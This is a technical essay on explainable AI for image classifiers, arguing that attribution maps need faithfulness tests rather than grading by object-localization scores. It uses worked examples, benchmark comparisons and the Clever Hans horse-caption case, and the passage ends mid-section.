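# Explaining an image classifier is not locating an object: why explanations need their own tests

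## What do an attribution map and an object locator each try to get right?

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heatmap that scores each part of an input, such as a region of a photograph, by its importance to a model's output. The method that produces the map is called an explainer, and it is separate from the model whose output it explains. Object localization is the task of finding where an object is in an image and marking it with a box or with a mask that covers its pixels. The two results can look nearly identical, such as a bright patch over a dog, and researchers often grade an attribution map by how well it covers a box that a person drew around the object. Whether that grade is a good test of an explanation depends on what each task has to get right.

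The model in question is usually an image classifier. It takes in the pixel values of an image and puts out one number for each class it can name. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained one on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with labels from 1000 classes. Theirs was a convolutional network, whose layers slide small learned filters across the image. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. At the end the network computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

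$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The classifier's output doesn't include any positions. A high probability for "Pomeranian" doesn't show whether the dog's face, its fur or the lawn behind it raised the score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an explainer as a function that takes a model and an input with $d$ features and returns $d$ scores, one for each feature's contribution to the prediction. They point out that there are $d$ unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit, and there is no independent record of the true importances to choose among them. Each explainer therefore uses its own definition of importance.

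### Three ways to make a map

Gradient methods treat importance as sensitivity. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a case where the answer is obvious. If the class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, the size of each pixel's weight would give its importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, much as a tangent line approximates a curve. The weights of the approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

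$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel's red, green and blue values. The explainer then ignores the signs and keeps the largest of the three magnitudes for each pixel. A pixel is bright in the finished map if a tiny change to it would change the class score a lot.

Measuring sensitivity to tiny changes can miss a feature that matters. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this problem saturation. Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero, even for a feature whose removal would change the prediction substantially. For example, a dog's face could be so clear that retouching it slightly barely changes the score, while covering it would lower the score substantially.

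Class activation mapping, or CAM, instead divides up the score itself. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network pools each feature map into a single number by averaging over all positions, and the class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that the network learned for that feature map and class $c$. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, and setting the bias term to zero as Zhou and colleagues do, the score is

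$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference to the total, so one can add up over the feature maps first and over the positions afterwards:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \Big)$$

The sum in brackets has one value for each position, and those values are the map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The map for a class is the sum of the last layer's feature maps, each multiplied by its weight for that class. Suppose that only two feature maps count towards "dog": one that responds to snouts, with weight 3, and one that responds to grass, with weight 1. A position with a snout value of 2 and no grass gets 6, and a position on the lawn with a grass value of 2 and no snout gets 2. The values at all positions add up to the class score.

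The division is exact only over the grid of the last layer. In two of the networks that Zhou and colleagues tested, that grid was 14 by 14 positions, and the explainer stretches it to the size of the photograph. Each position also draws on a patch of the image around it, so the edges of the bright region are approximate. The map depends on the class, as it should. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

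CAM's drawback is that many networks do not end this way. To use it on one, an engineer has to replace the final layers and retrain, which in most of the cases that Zhou and colleagues tried cost 1 to 2 percentage points of classification accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, kept the weighted sum and changed where the weights come from. Instead of reading them off the last layer, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every position of a feature map $A^k$, and averages over the $Z$ positions:

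$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only positions that count in favour of the class. On a network that already has the final layers CAM requires, these weights match CAM's own up to a constant factor. On other networks, a feature map may raise the class score in one corner of the image and lower it in another, and a single averaged weight cannot represent both effects.

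Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network at all. They change the input and record what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In the survey's notation, the score of a patch $p$ is

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x))$$

where $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the image with that patch replaced. One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible the most probable class became "tennis ball". A photograph of a car gave a less expected result. The strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, yet the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

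Two later methods, RISE and LIME, hide random parts of the image many times over. RISE gives a pixel a high score if the class score tended to stay high when that pixel was visible. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as the scores. All these methods need many runs of the model, and all must replace what they remove with a flat grey, a blur, or content from a generative model. The choice matters because an image with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training set. Wang and colleagues note that when the output falls, it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from losing the feature and how much from the disturbance itself.

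The three families define importance differently, so their maps may disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient map measures the effect of tiny changes to the input while a perturbation map measures the effect of removing parts of it, and the two effects can differ in the same network. A map is therefore uninformative until the reader knows how it was made.

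### Finding the object

Object localization has a much more settled definition. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines it as deciding, for each pixel in an image that contains an object of a single class, whether the pixel belongs to the object. The answer is a mask of ones and zeros or, more coarsely, a box. If the training images come with masks or boxes, the task is fully supervised. Drawing these by hand is expensive, so researchers also study weakly supervised localization, in which the training images carry only a label such as "duck". The system must then locate objects without having been given any positions during training.

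CAM was an early answer to that problem as well as a way to explain classifiers. Zhou and colleagues took the map for a class, kept the positions whose value exceeded 20% of the map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. The ImageNet localization challenge allows five guesses per image, each a class with a box. With a somewhat more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, their best network failed on 37.1% of test images, a striking result for a network that had not trained on any boxes. AlexNet, an older network that did train on boxes, failed on 34.2%. That comparison slightly favors CAM, since a fully supervised version of the newer network design failed on only 26.7%.

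Researchers also used other explanation methods to locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the 2013 challenge and had a localization error of 46.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from Grad-CAM maps with a threshold of 15%. In each case, they displayed an array of numbers as a heatmap to explain the classifier's output and thresholded the same array to locate the object.

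A good explanation can be a poor location when the classifier needs only part of the object. Zhou and colleagues show maps for "briard", a breed of dog, and for "hen" that cover the animal's head. If the network does recognise a briard by its head, a map of the head explains the classification well but locates the dog poorly, because most of the dog lies outside the box. Simonyan and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2013 and used colour segmentation to spread their maps from the part that best identifies the object to the rest of it. Choe and colleagues, who study localization, treat CAM's focus on such parts as a limitation.

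Much of the later work on weakly supervised localization tries to overcome this. Some methods hide the most informative region during training so that the network has to learn from other parts of the object, which changes the classifier as well as the map. Others separate classification from localization. In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) describe a system that uses one frozen network to extract features and two small trainable branches, one to name the class and one to find the object. Given the correct class, it placed an acceptable box on 77.9% of ImageNet images, against 59.0% for CAM. Part of that gap comes from a stronger underlying network. With the same network design as several earlier systems, TriLite reached 71.7%, compared with 68.8% for the best of them. The branch that finds the object works independently of the branch that names it, so its map may cover the whole dog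 without explaining why the system answered "dog".

Background can also give the two tasks different correct answers. Choe and colleagues use the example of ducks, which are photographed with water more often than with visible feet. If a system scored every patch of an image by the true probability that a picture with such a patch is labeled "duck", water would score higher than feet, and no threshold could include the feet and leave out the water. The system would fail at localization, and knowing more about which patches predict the label would not help. Only examining a particular classifier can show whether it relies on water. If it does, a correct attribution map has to mark the water.

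People also want the two results for different reasons. A robot that has to pick up a cup needs only the cup's position. People use the region highlighted by an explanation for a further task, such as checking a decision or finding a bias the model has learned. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) observe in *The XAI alignment problem* that nobody asks for an explanation merely to learn where something is.

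| | Attribution map | Object localization |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An image, a trained classifier and a class | An image, sometimes with the class |
| Output | An importance score for each pixel or region | A box or a mask |
| Training signal | Usually none for the explainer; the classifier learns from image labels | Boxes or masks; image labels alone if weakly supervised |
| Correct answer | The parts of the image that the classifier used for its output | The full extent of the object |
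| Use | Understanding or checking the classifier | Knowing where the object is |

The correct answer for an object locator depends only on the picture, so it is the same whichever program does the locating. A correct attribution map shows which parts of the picture a particular classifier used, so it can change with the classifier. For example, two classifiers can both label a photograph "dog", one using the dog's face and the other using the lawn. Their correct attribution maps then differ, even though the dog's location is the same.

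### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". The paper is about language models, but its definitions have carried over to work on images. Some authors say "truthfulness" or "fidelity" instead of "faithfulness". In work on images, plausibility often means agreement with an annotation, which is the box or mask that a person drew.

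An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives the example of a photograph that a network classified as "potted plant". The Grad-CAM map covered the plant, as a person would expect. HiResCAM, a variant that leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging and applies the gradient at each position separately, showed that the network had also used other parts of the image. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, the paper proves that HiResCAM maps reflect the locations the model used, and that Grad-CAM maps carry no such guarantee. In this example, the Grad-CAM map was plausible but unfaithful, while the HiResCAM map was faithful but, to most people, less plausible. The faithful map can also be the more plausible one, as in another of the paper's examples, where HiResCAM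 marked the correct object and Grad-CAM did not.

Proofs of this kind are rare, and they cover only locations. Even a faithful map does not show what information the network used from the region it marks. In Jin and colleagues' example of brain scans, a bright region over a tumour does not show a doctor which feature of the tumour led the model to a high grade. The doctor fills in that step from medical knowledge, and may fill in one that the model never took. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, partly because any explanation short enough to read is an approximation that loses information, so on some inputs it will differ from what the model did. They want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice for a given model and kind of input.

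## How did localization scores come to grade explanations?

A researcher comparing two attribution maps of the same photograph has no record of how much each part of the image actually mattered to the classifier. Object locations are much easier to get, because large public photograph collections such as ImageNet, PASCAL VOC and COCO already include boxes or masks around the objects. A short program can then compare a map with a box. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers went from using attribution maps to find objects to using annotated objects to rate attribution maps.

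### From maps to boxes

Simonyan and colleagues treated localization as an additional use for their gradient maps. They expected the brightest pixels to mark the object, writing that "one can expect that such pixels correspond to the object location". For their colour segmentation, they took the brightest 5% of pixels as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background. Their localization error was 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for the fully supervised system they had entered the year before. This was good evidence that the maps contain information about where objects are, but it was no evidence of whether the classifier had used the bright pixels, and they didn't claim it was.

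Zhou and colleagues relied on localization a little more. They took the difference between the maps for "dome" and "palace" as a sign that the method works as expected. They then promised to demonstrate this quantitatively, and the test they reported was object localization.

Both papers followed the scoring rule of the ImageNet challenge, which compares a predicted box $b$ with the annotated box $B$ by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the area they cover together:

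$$\mathrm{IoU}(b,B)=\frac{|b\cap B|}{|b\cup B|}$$

A box counts as correct if its IoU reaches 0.5, and the localization error is the share of the $N$ test images on which the box falls short:

$$\mathrm{Error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(b_n,B_n)<0.5\big]$$

The challenge also counts an image as an error if the system predicts the wrong class. Many later comparisons give the explainer the correct class, so they score only the box.

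An invented 5-by-5 map explaining the class "dog" shows how the scores work. The annotated box covers the twelve bold cells, and the dog's face is near row 2, column 2.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **10** | **6** | **3** | **0** |
| Row 3 | 1 | **6** | **4** | **3** | **1** |
| Row 4 | 0 | **3** | **3** | **1** | **1** |
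| Row 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With CAM's usual threshold of 20% of the maximum, only values above 2 remain. The tightest box around them covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 2 to 4. All nine of its cells lie inside the 12-cell annotation, so the IoU is 9/12, or 0.75, and the image counts as a success.

### One point instead of a box

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced a simpler test, the pointing game. Their explainer starts from a class output and passes a probability down through the network, layer by layer, along the connections that raised the output. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which removes whatever the two have in common. They wrote that their ultimate goal went beyond explaining a classifier's decision, because they wanted maps that could pick out one object in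 a crowded scene. The pointing game measures that ability. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies on any annotated object of the named class, and otherwise a miss:

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\frac{\#\text{Hits}}{\#\text{Hits}+\#\text{Misses}}$$

They computed this for each class and averaged the results. In the small example, the map's highest value is the 10 in row 2, column 2, which lies inside the annotation, so the map counts as a hit.

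The pointing game suits explanations better than a box score in one respect, because a map doesn't have to cover the whole object. A map that marks only a dog's head can still score a hit. But the test supplies the correct label whether or not the classifier would have predicted it, so some of the maps it grades don't explain any decision the classifier made.

Two of the paper's examples show how the annotation determines what counts as a failure. A map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and Zhang and colleagues listed it as a typical failure, in which the network focuses on the wrong object because faucets often appear with sinks. In another photograph, the map for "father" concentrated on the child, which they took as a useful sign that the classifier relies on a child being present to identify a father. Both maps may be faithful to their classifiers, but the first is a miss in the pointing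 game because the annotation covers only the sink.

### Localization as a mark of quality

Grad-CAM made localization part of the definition of a good explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that a good visual explanation should be class-discriminative, meaning it should "localize the target category in the image". In their tests, Grad-CAM's bounding-box error was slightly lower than CAM's with one guess (56.5% against 57.2%) and slightly higher with five (46.4% against 45.1%).

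Selvaraju and colleagues also changed the pointing game. The original version never tests a map for a class that is absent from the picture, so it doesn't penalize an explainer that highlights something for every class. They drew a map for each of the classifier's five most probable classes. For an absent class, the map scored a hit if its highest value stayed below a set threshold. Under these rules, Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop scored 60.30%. Contrastive Excitation Backprop had scored 53.8% on COCO under the original rules, with the same network. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though both papers call the test the pointing game.

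Selvaraju and colleagues tested localization and faithfulness separately. They counted the box errors and the pointing game as evidence that people can interpret the maps, and they tested faithfulness by comparing the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image.

A year later, Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, proposed object localization as "a possible metric" for saliency maps in general. They trained a second network to produce a mask for any image and class. On ImageNet, with GoogLeNet as the classifier, boxes from its masks had a localization error of 36.9%, compared with 41.7% for gradient maps.

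Dabkowski and Gal's paper also defines what a saliency map should show, and the definition doesn't fit the metric well. One candidate is the smallest region that is enough on its own for a confident classification. In a photograph of several seals, that region was very small. It contained parts of one seal's face, with the whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90% confident. A map that showed exactly this region would have a low IoU with a box around a whole seal. The other candidate is the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification, which was much larger in the same photograph. They trained their explainer to satisfy both definitions, which brings its masks closer to whole objects than the first alone would.

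Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended the pointing game from the highest point to the whole map. Score-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score rises when only the region highlighted by that feature map stays visible. To measure the quality of its maps "through localization ability", they added up the values inside the annotated box and divided by the total:

$$\mathrm{Share}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B}L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)}L_{ij}}$$

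*Score-CAM* calls this the energy-based pointing game. In the small example, the values inside the annotation add up to 41 out of 50 for the whole map, or 82%. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Score-CAM averaged 63.7% and Grad-CAM 48.1%. Like the Grad-CAM paper, *Score-CAM* tests faithfulness separately. It also criticizes much earlier work for treating visual explanation as a way to do localization and neglecting its use in analysing the model.

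*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) systematically reviews 361 papers and groups their quantitative evaluation methods under twelve properties an explanation might have. Because a single method can measure some of these properties but not others, the review recommends choosing several methods that together cover as many properties as possible. Using only a localization score does not meet that recommendation.

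### What moves a score while the explanation stays the same

A box score depends heavily on the threshold. The following results all come from the small map above, with the same twelve-cell annotation.

| Threshold (share of maximum) | Predicted box | IoU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | The whole grid, 25 cells | 12/25 = 0.48 | Error |
| 20% | Rows 2–4, columns 2–4, 9 cells | 9/12 = 0.75 | Correct |
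| 50% | Rows 2–3, columns 2–3, 4 cells | 4/12 = 0.33 | Error |

The importance scores are identical in all three rows, so the difference between success and failure here comes entirely from converting the map to a box. A person who looks at the heatmap to understand the classifier doesn't apply a threshold.

The best threshold also varies by explainer. Zhang and colleagues set it as a multiple of each map's mean value and chose the multiple for each explainer on a separate set of images. The chosen multiple was 5 for gradient maps and 1 for CAM. Using the same multiple for all would have put some explainers at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their maps.

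Localization error also depends on the rule for drawing boxes. When Zhou and colleagues drew one box per predicted class from their best network's maps, the error on the ImageNet test set was 42.9%. They then kept the same network and maps but divided the five allowed guesses differently, with a tight and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and a loose box for the third. The error fell to 37.1%.

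The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two explainers. Contrastive Excitation Backprop was the best of the explainers Zhang and colleagues tried in the pointing game. In their box test on ImageNet, it had an error of 57.0%, while the plain version of the same method had 38.7%, the lowest in the comparison. They explained that the contrastive version usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. In an extreme case on the small grid, a map whose only non-zero cell is over the dog's face would score a hit in the pointing game and 100% in the energy-based version, but its IoU would be 1/12.

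Resolution also affects localization scores. The original GoogLeNet classified images better than the version that Zhou and colleagues adapted for CAM, but it localized them worse, with an error of 49.3% against 43.0%. They attributed this to its final grid, which has 7 by 7 positions instead of 14 by 14. That is plausible, but the adapted network also had different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution. In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues allowed for coarse maps by widening every annotation by 15 pixels. If an image's shorter side is 224 pixels and the map has 7 positions along that side, each position covers 32 pixels, so the allowance is about half a position.

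The energy-based score needs no threshold, but it is sensitive to the map's background level. If an explainer added 1 to every cell of the small map, the order of the cells would stay the same, so the pointing game would still give a hit, but the share inside the box would fall from 82% to 71% (53/75).

### How well does the middle of the picture do?

Photographers tend to center their subject and fill the frame with it, so a guess that ignores both the image and the classifier can score well. In the small example, the central cell is inside the annotation, and a 3-by-3 box in the middle of the grid has an IoU of 0.75, the same as the map's box at its best threshold.

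Dabkowski and Gal measured this on ImageNet. A centred rectangle covering half the image had a localization error of 46.3%, lower than the published errors of CAM (48.1%) and of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (57.8%), an explainer that passes the class score back through the network to the pixels. A box around the whole image had an error of 59.7%, so it succeeded on about 40% of the images. The IoU of such a box is the fraction of the image that the annotated box covers, so in those images an annotated box takes up more than half the frame.

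The table shows the percentage of centre guesses that were correct in three papers. In every row, the explainer or localizer received the correct class. The pointing-game rows are for GoogLeNet. In "difficult" images, the named objects cover less than a quarter of the picture and another class is also present.

| Test | Centre guess | CAM | Best method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, PASCAL VOC, all images (Zhang and colleagues) | 69.5 | 80.8 | 85.1 |
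| Pointing game, PASCAL VOC, difficult images | 42.6 | 61.9 | 72.3 |
| Pointing game, COCO, all images | 27.7 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| Pointing game, COCO, difficult images | 19.4 | 35.0 | 48.3 |
| Box with IoU above 0.5, ImageNet (Dabkowski and Gal) | 53.7 | 51.9 | 63.1 |
| Box at the best threshold, ImageNet (Choe and colleagues) | 52.5 | 63.5 | 63.8 |

A pointing score of 70% would be no better than guessing the image centre on PASCAL VOC, but excellent on COCO. On one older network, LRP scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC, slightly below the centre guess. CAM scores below the centre guess in one of the two ImageNet rows and eleven points above it in the other. Those two tests use different networks, thresholds and forms of the centre guess.

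The energy-based pointing game has a similar baseline. A uniform map, which has the same value everywhere, puts a share of its total inside the box equal to the box's share of the picture. In the small example, that is 12/25, or 48%. Wang and colleagues removed every photograph in which the object filled more than half the frame, because large objects would make their test too easy. A uniform map would therefore have averaged at most 50% on the remaining photographs. Six of the eight explainers they compared, including Grad-CAM, scored below 50%. They didn't test a uniform map, so the results don't show whether any of the six beat that baseline, or by how much.

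### CAM and its successors under equal conditions

Weakly supervised localization, where the score does measure the right thing, provides the clearest evidence of how far these choices can distort a comparison. Between 2016 and 2019, methods meant to widen CAM's maps reported increasingly good results. The reported share of images with both the right class and a good box rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet, and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

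Choe and colleagues found that the papers had not compared methods on equal terms. CAM used a threshold of 20% of the maximum, and a later method, CutMix, used 15%. One paper searched over a grid of thresholds, and another picked its threshold after looking at a few example images. Several chose their settings by checking results on the test set. Choosing settings this way uses human-drawn boxes, although the methods were supposed to learn from image labels alone.

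A fixed threshold can make a map look better than it is. In one of their examples, CAM's map has a sharp peak on a duck's face, while two later methods spread their scores over the body. At a single fixed threshold the later methods produce bigger boxes. With the best threshold for each map, the boxes are about equally good. Choe and colleagues therefore proposed to score each method at its own best threshold $\tau$, where $b_n(\tau)$ is the box that the threshold yields on image $n$:

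$$\mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_{\tau}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(b_n(\tau),B_n)\ge 0.5\big]$$

They then retrained CAM and five later methods with three network designs on three image collections. They tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them using the same small set of annotated images for every method. For the third collection, OpenImages, they used a pixel-by-pixel score that also doesn't depend on a single threshold.

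Nearly all of the reported progress disappeared. CAM averaged 63.8% over the nine combinations, and the best later method averaged 0.2 points more. The centre guess averaged 52.3%, and on CUB it beat two thirds of the random trials. A simple network that trained directly on the few annotated images, instead of using them to choose settings, averaged 75.7%.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) made the test even stricter in an extended version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. They averaged the box scores over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and evaluated each network at the end of its training rather than at its best point during training. All five later methods now averaged 0.5 to 3.7 points below CAM. The first paper had called the field's recent gains "illusory", while the second says only that they may overestimate the actual advances.

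This result affects explanation papers that report the same scores, because a difference of a few points between two explainers can come from the threshold or the tuning even when neither map locates the object better. The result concerns localization and doesn't show that any of the maps are unfaithful.

Choosing the best threshold with annotated boxes makes the comparison fairer, but it also raises scores above what a user without boxes could expect. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) chose the trained model using class labels alone and the threshold using the image itself, and localization performance fell significantly. When they used automatically generated boxes for both choices, performance recovered to a level comparable to that with human-drawn boxes.

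## Why is a human-drawn box the wrong answer key for an explanation?

Equal tuning and a fair threshold make a localization score a better measure of localization, but Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that localization is the wrong thing to grade an explainer on (XAI is short for explainable AI). They first show how common the practice is, using counts from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. According to those counts, 312 papers proposed a new explainer between 2014 and 2020, and 181 of them included a quantitative evaluation. Of those 181, 62 tested plausibility, more than tested any other of the review's twelve properties. The 62 include papers that measured plausibility in any way, not only by agreement with a box or mask.

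### The model as the source of the answer

The May 2023 version of the paper, *The XAI alignment problem*, compares explanation with localization directly. It builds on the point that people ask for an explanation to learn how the model arrived at its output, not just where something is. The correct answer for an explainer is therefore the model's decision process. An annotator draws a box from the photograph and knows nothing about the model, so the box can't contain that answer.

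The version of May 2025 is a position paper with a broader target. It defines plausibility as the similarity between a human explanation and a machine one,

$$P=\text{similarity}(E^{\text{human}},E^{\text{AI}})$$

and asks whether $P$ is a valid measure of how well a system explains itself. Jin and colleagues say no, for two reasons taken together. Models make errors and learn biases and shortcuts, and a main purpose of explanations is to reveal them. But nothing in the definition of $P$ gives credit for revealing a flaw. If a model has learned something a person would not expect, an explainer can raise $P$ by hiding it. They compare the explainer's role to that of a peer reviewer or a red team, whose job is to find problems, and argue that selecting explainers for plausibility gives them an incentive to make the model look good.

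The conclusion has also become stronger. An earlier version only declined to recommend plausibility as a criterion, while the 2025 version asks researchers to stop using it to evaluate or optimize explainers. The 2025 version still accepts plausibility as an intermediate measurement, for example to check whether maps look less convincing when predictions are wrong. It also distinguishes training a model to use sensible features from choosing an explainer that displays them.

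*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already made the central point in warning of a "pitfall of plausibility". Metrics that compare a map with prior human knowledge use a standard set without reference to the model, and the model's true mechanism may not match it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, likewise classifies localization metrics as measures of plausibility.

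According to an online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, comparing an explanation with a reference can test fidelity when the way the dataset was generated fixes the reason for each label, but tests plausibility when the reference comes from human judgment. So the objection to ordinary human-drawn boxes, which record human judgment, doesn't rule out every comparison with a marked region.

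A system could even score highly on plausibility without using the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe text generators that learn from human-written explanations and then produce similar ones for a model's decisions. The results may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Similarly, an object detector presented as an explainer could match every human-drawn box, regardless of what the image classifier had used.

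### A bat classifier that relies on the hitter

A small invented model shows how large the mismatch can be. Its score for "baseball bat" is a weighted sum of four parts of a photograph:

$$S = 1\cdot\text{bat}+3\cdot\text{hitter}+2\cdot\text{glove}+0\cdot\text{background}$$

Each part counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if something covers it. A photograph with every part visible scores 6.

When the score is a plain sum, explanation methods have little room to differ. Covering the hitter lowers the score by 3, and the derivative of the score with respect to the hitter is also 3. The two values also match for the other parts, so the true map is (1, 3, 2, 0).

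Suppose the annotation covers only the bat, as it would in a dataset where the class is "baseball bat". The table compares the true map with a map that marks only the bat.

| | True map (1, 3, 2, 0) | Bat-only map (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Hitter | Bat |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Share of the total inside the annotation | 1/6, or 17% | 100% |
| Predicted drop if the hitter is covered | 3 | 0 |
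| Actual drop if the hitter is covered | 3 | 3 |

The bat-only map gets a perfect score on both localization measures but is wrong about where five sixths of the model's score comes from. IoU also rates the true map poorly. If the bat, the hitter and the glove take up equal areas, a threshold of 20% of the maximum keeps all three, and the true map's IoU is 1/3. At 50%, only the hitter and the glove remain, so the IoU is zero.

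The error would matter to anyone planning to use this classifier. A photograph of a hitter with a glove and no bat scores 5, while a bat on a shop shelf scores 1. A reader could foresee both problems from the true map, but someone relying on the bat-only map would expect the classifier to work well in the shop.

### Using part of the object

The bat classifier relies on things outside the annotation. A mismatch also arises when a classifier uses only part of the annotated area. In the briard and seal photographs, for example, the head or face may have been enough for the classifier, and including the rest of the animal would make the explanation worse.

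Suppose a classifier uses a fraction $p$ of the annotated region and nothing outside it. A mask that marks exactly what the classifier used shares an area $p$ with the annotation, and the two together cover the whole annotation, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{p}{1}=p$$

If a classifier recognizes a dog only by its face, and the face makes up a quarter of the dog, a faithful mask has an IoU of 0.25 and fails the usual requirement of 0.5. To pass, the explainer would have to mark at least another quarter of the dog, all of it irrelevant to the classification. A researcher who chooses explainers by IoU will tend to favor those that fill in the object's outline, whether or not the classifier used the whole object.

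### Evidence against a class

Classifiers also use evidence against a class. If the bat classifier had a fifth part, a cricket wicket, with a weight of −2, then in a photograph that also contains a wicket, the score would be 4 and the true map would be (1, 3, 2, 0, −2). A box around the bat can't show that the wicket counted against "baseball bat", which anyone asking why the score was so low needs to know.

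Negative values also distort scores in the energy-based pointing game, because they shrink the map's total. With the wicket at −2, the bat's share rises from 1/6 to 1/4. At −5, the map would add up to 1 and the bat's share would be 100%. In all three cases the bat contributes 1 and the hitter matters three times as much as the bat. An explainer that replaces negative values with zero, as Grad-CAM does, avoids this distortion but discards the negative evidence.

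### The horse and the caption

The most valuable thing a map can reveal may lie outside the box. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. The classifier, an older kind that summarizes small local patterns across the image, recognized horses well. The researchers applied LRP, the explainer that passes the class score back to the pixels, and found that the map for "horse" was concentrated on a line of text in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried this text, which named the picture's source. The classifier had learned to use the text as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what people mean by the label.

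They confirmed this by changing the photographs. When they removed the caption from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the caption onto a picture of a car, the classifier called it a horse.

In the pointing game, a map that highlights the caption counts as a miss, because the annotation surrounds the horse. An explainer that marked the horse would have scored a hit and hidden the classifier's reliance on the caption. The car photograph is even harder to score by localization, because the classifier predicted "horse" and the picture contains no horse. Ordinary annotations mark only objects that are present, so they provide no target for explaining why a classifier predicted an object that is absent.

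A map that falls outside the box isn't automatically a discovery, however. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, say that such cases are arguably the most insightful ones, but their own work includes a counterexample. Their explainer gradually replaces a photograph $x_0$ with a neutral one, such as a blurred copy, and looks for an order of replacement that keeps the class probability $F$ high for as long as possible. If $x_{\varphi(t)}$ is the image after a fraction $t$ of its area has been replaced, the explainer tries to maximize the average probability along the way:

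$$P_{\uparrow}(\varphi)=\int_0^1 F\big(x_{\varphi(t)}\big)\,dt$$

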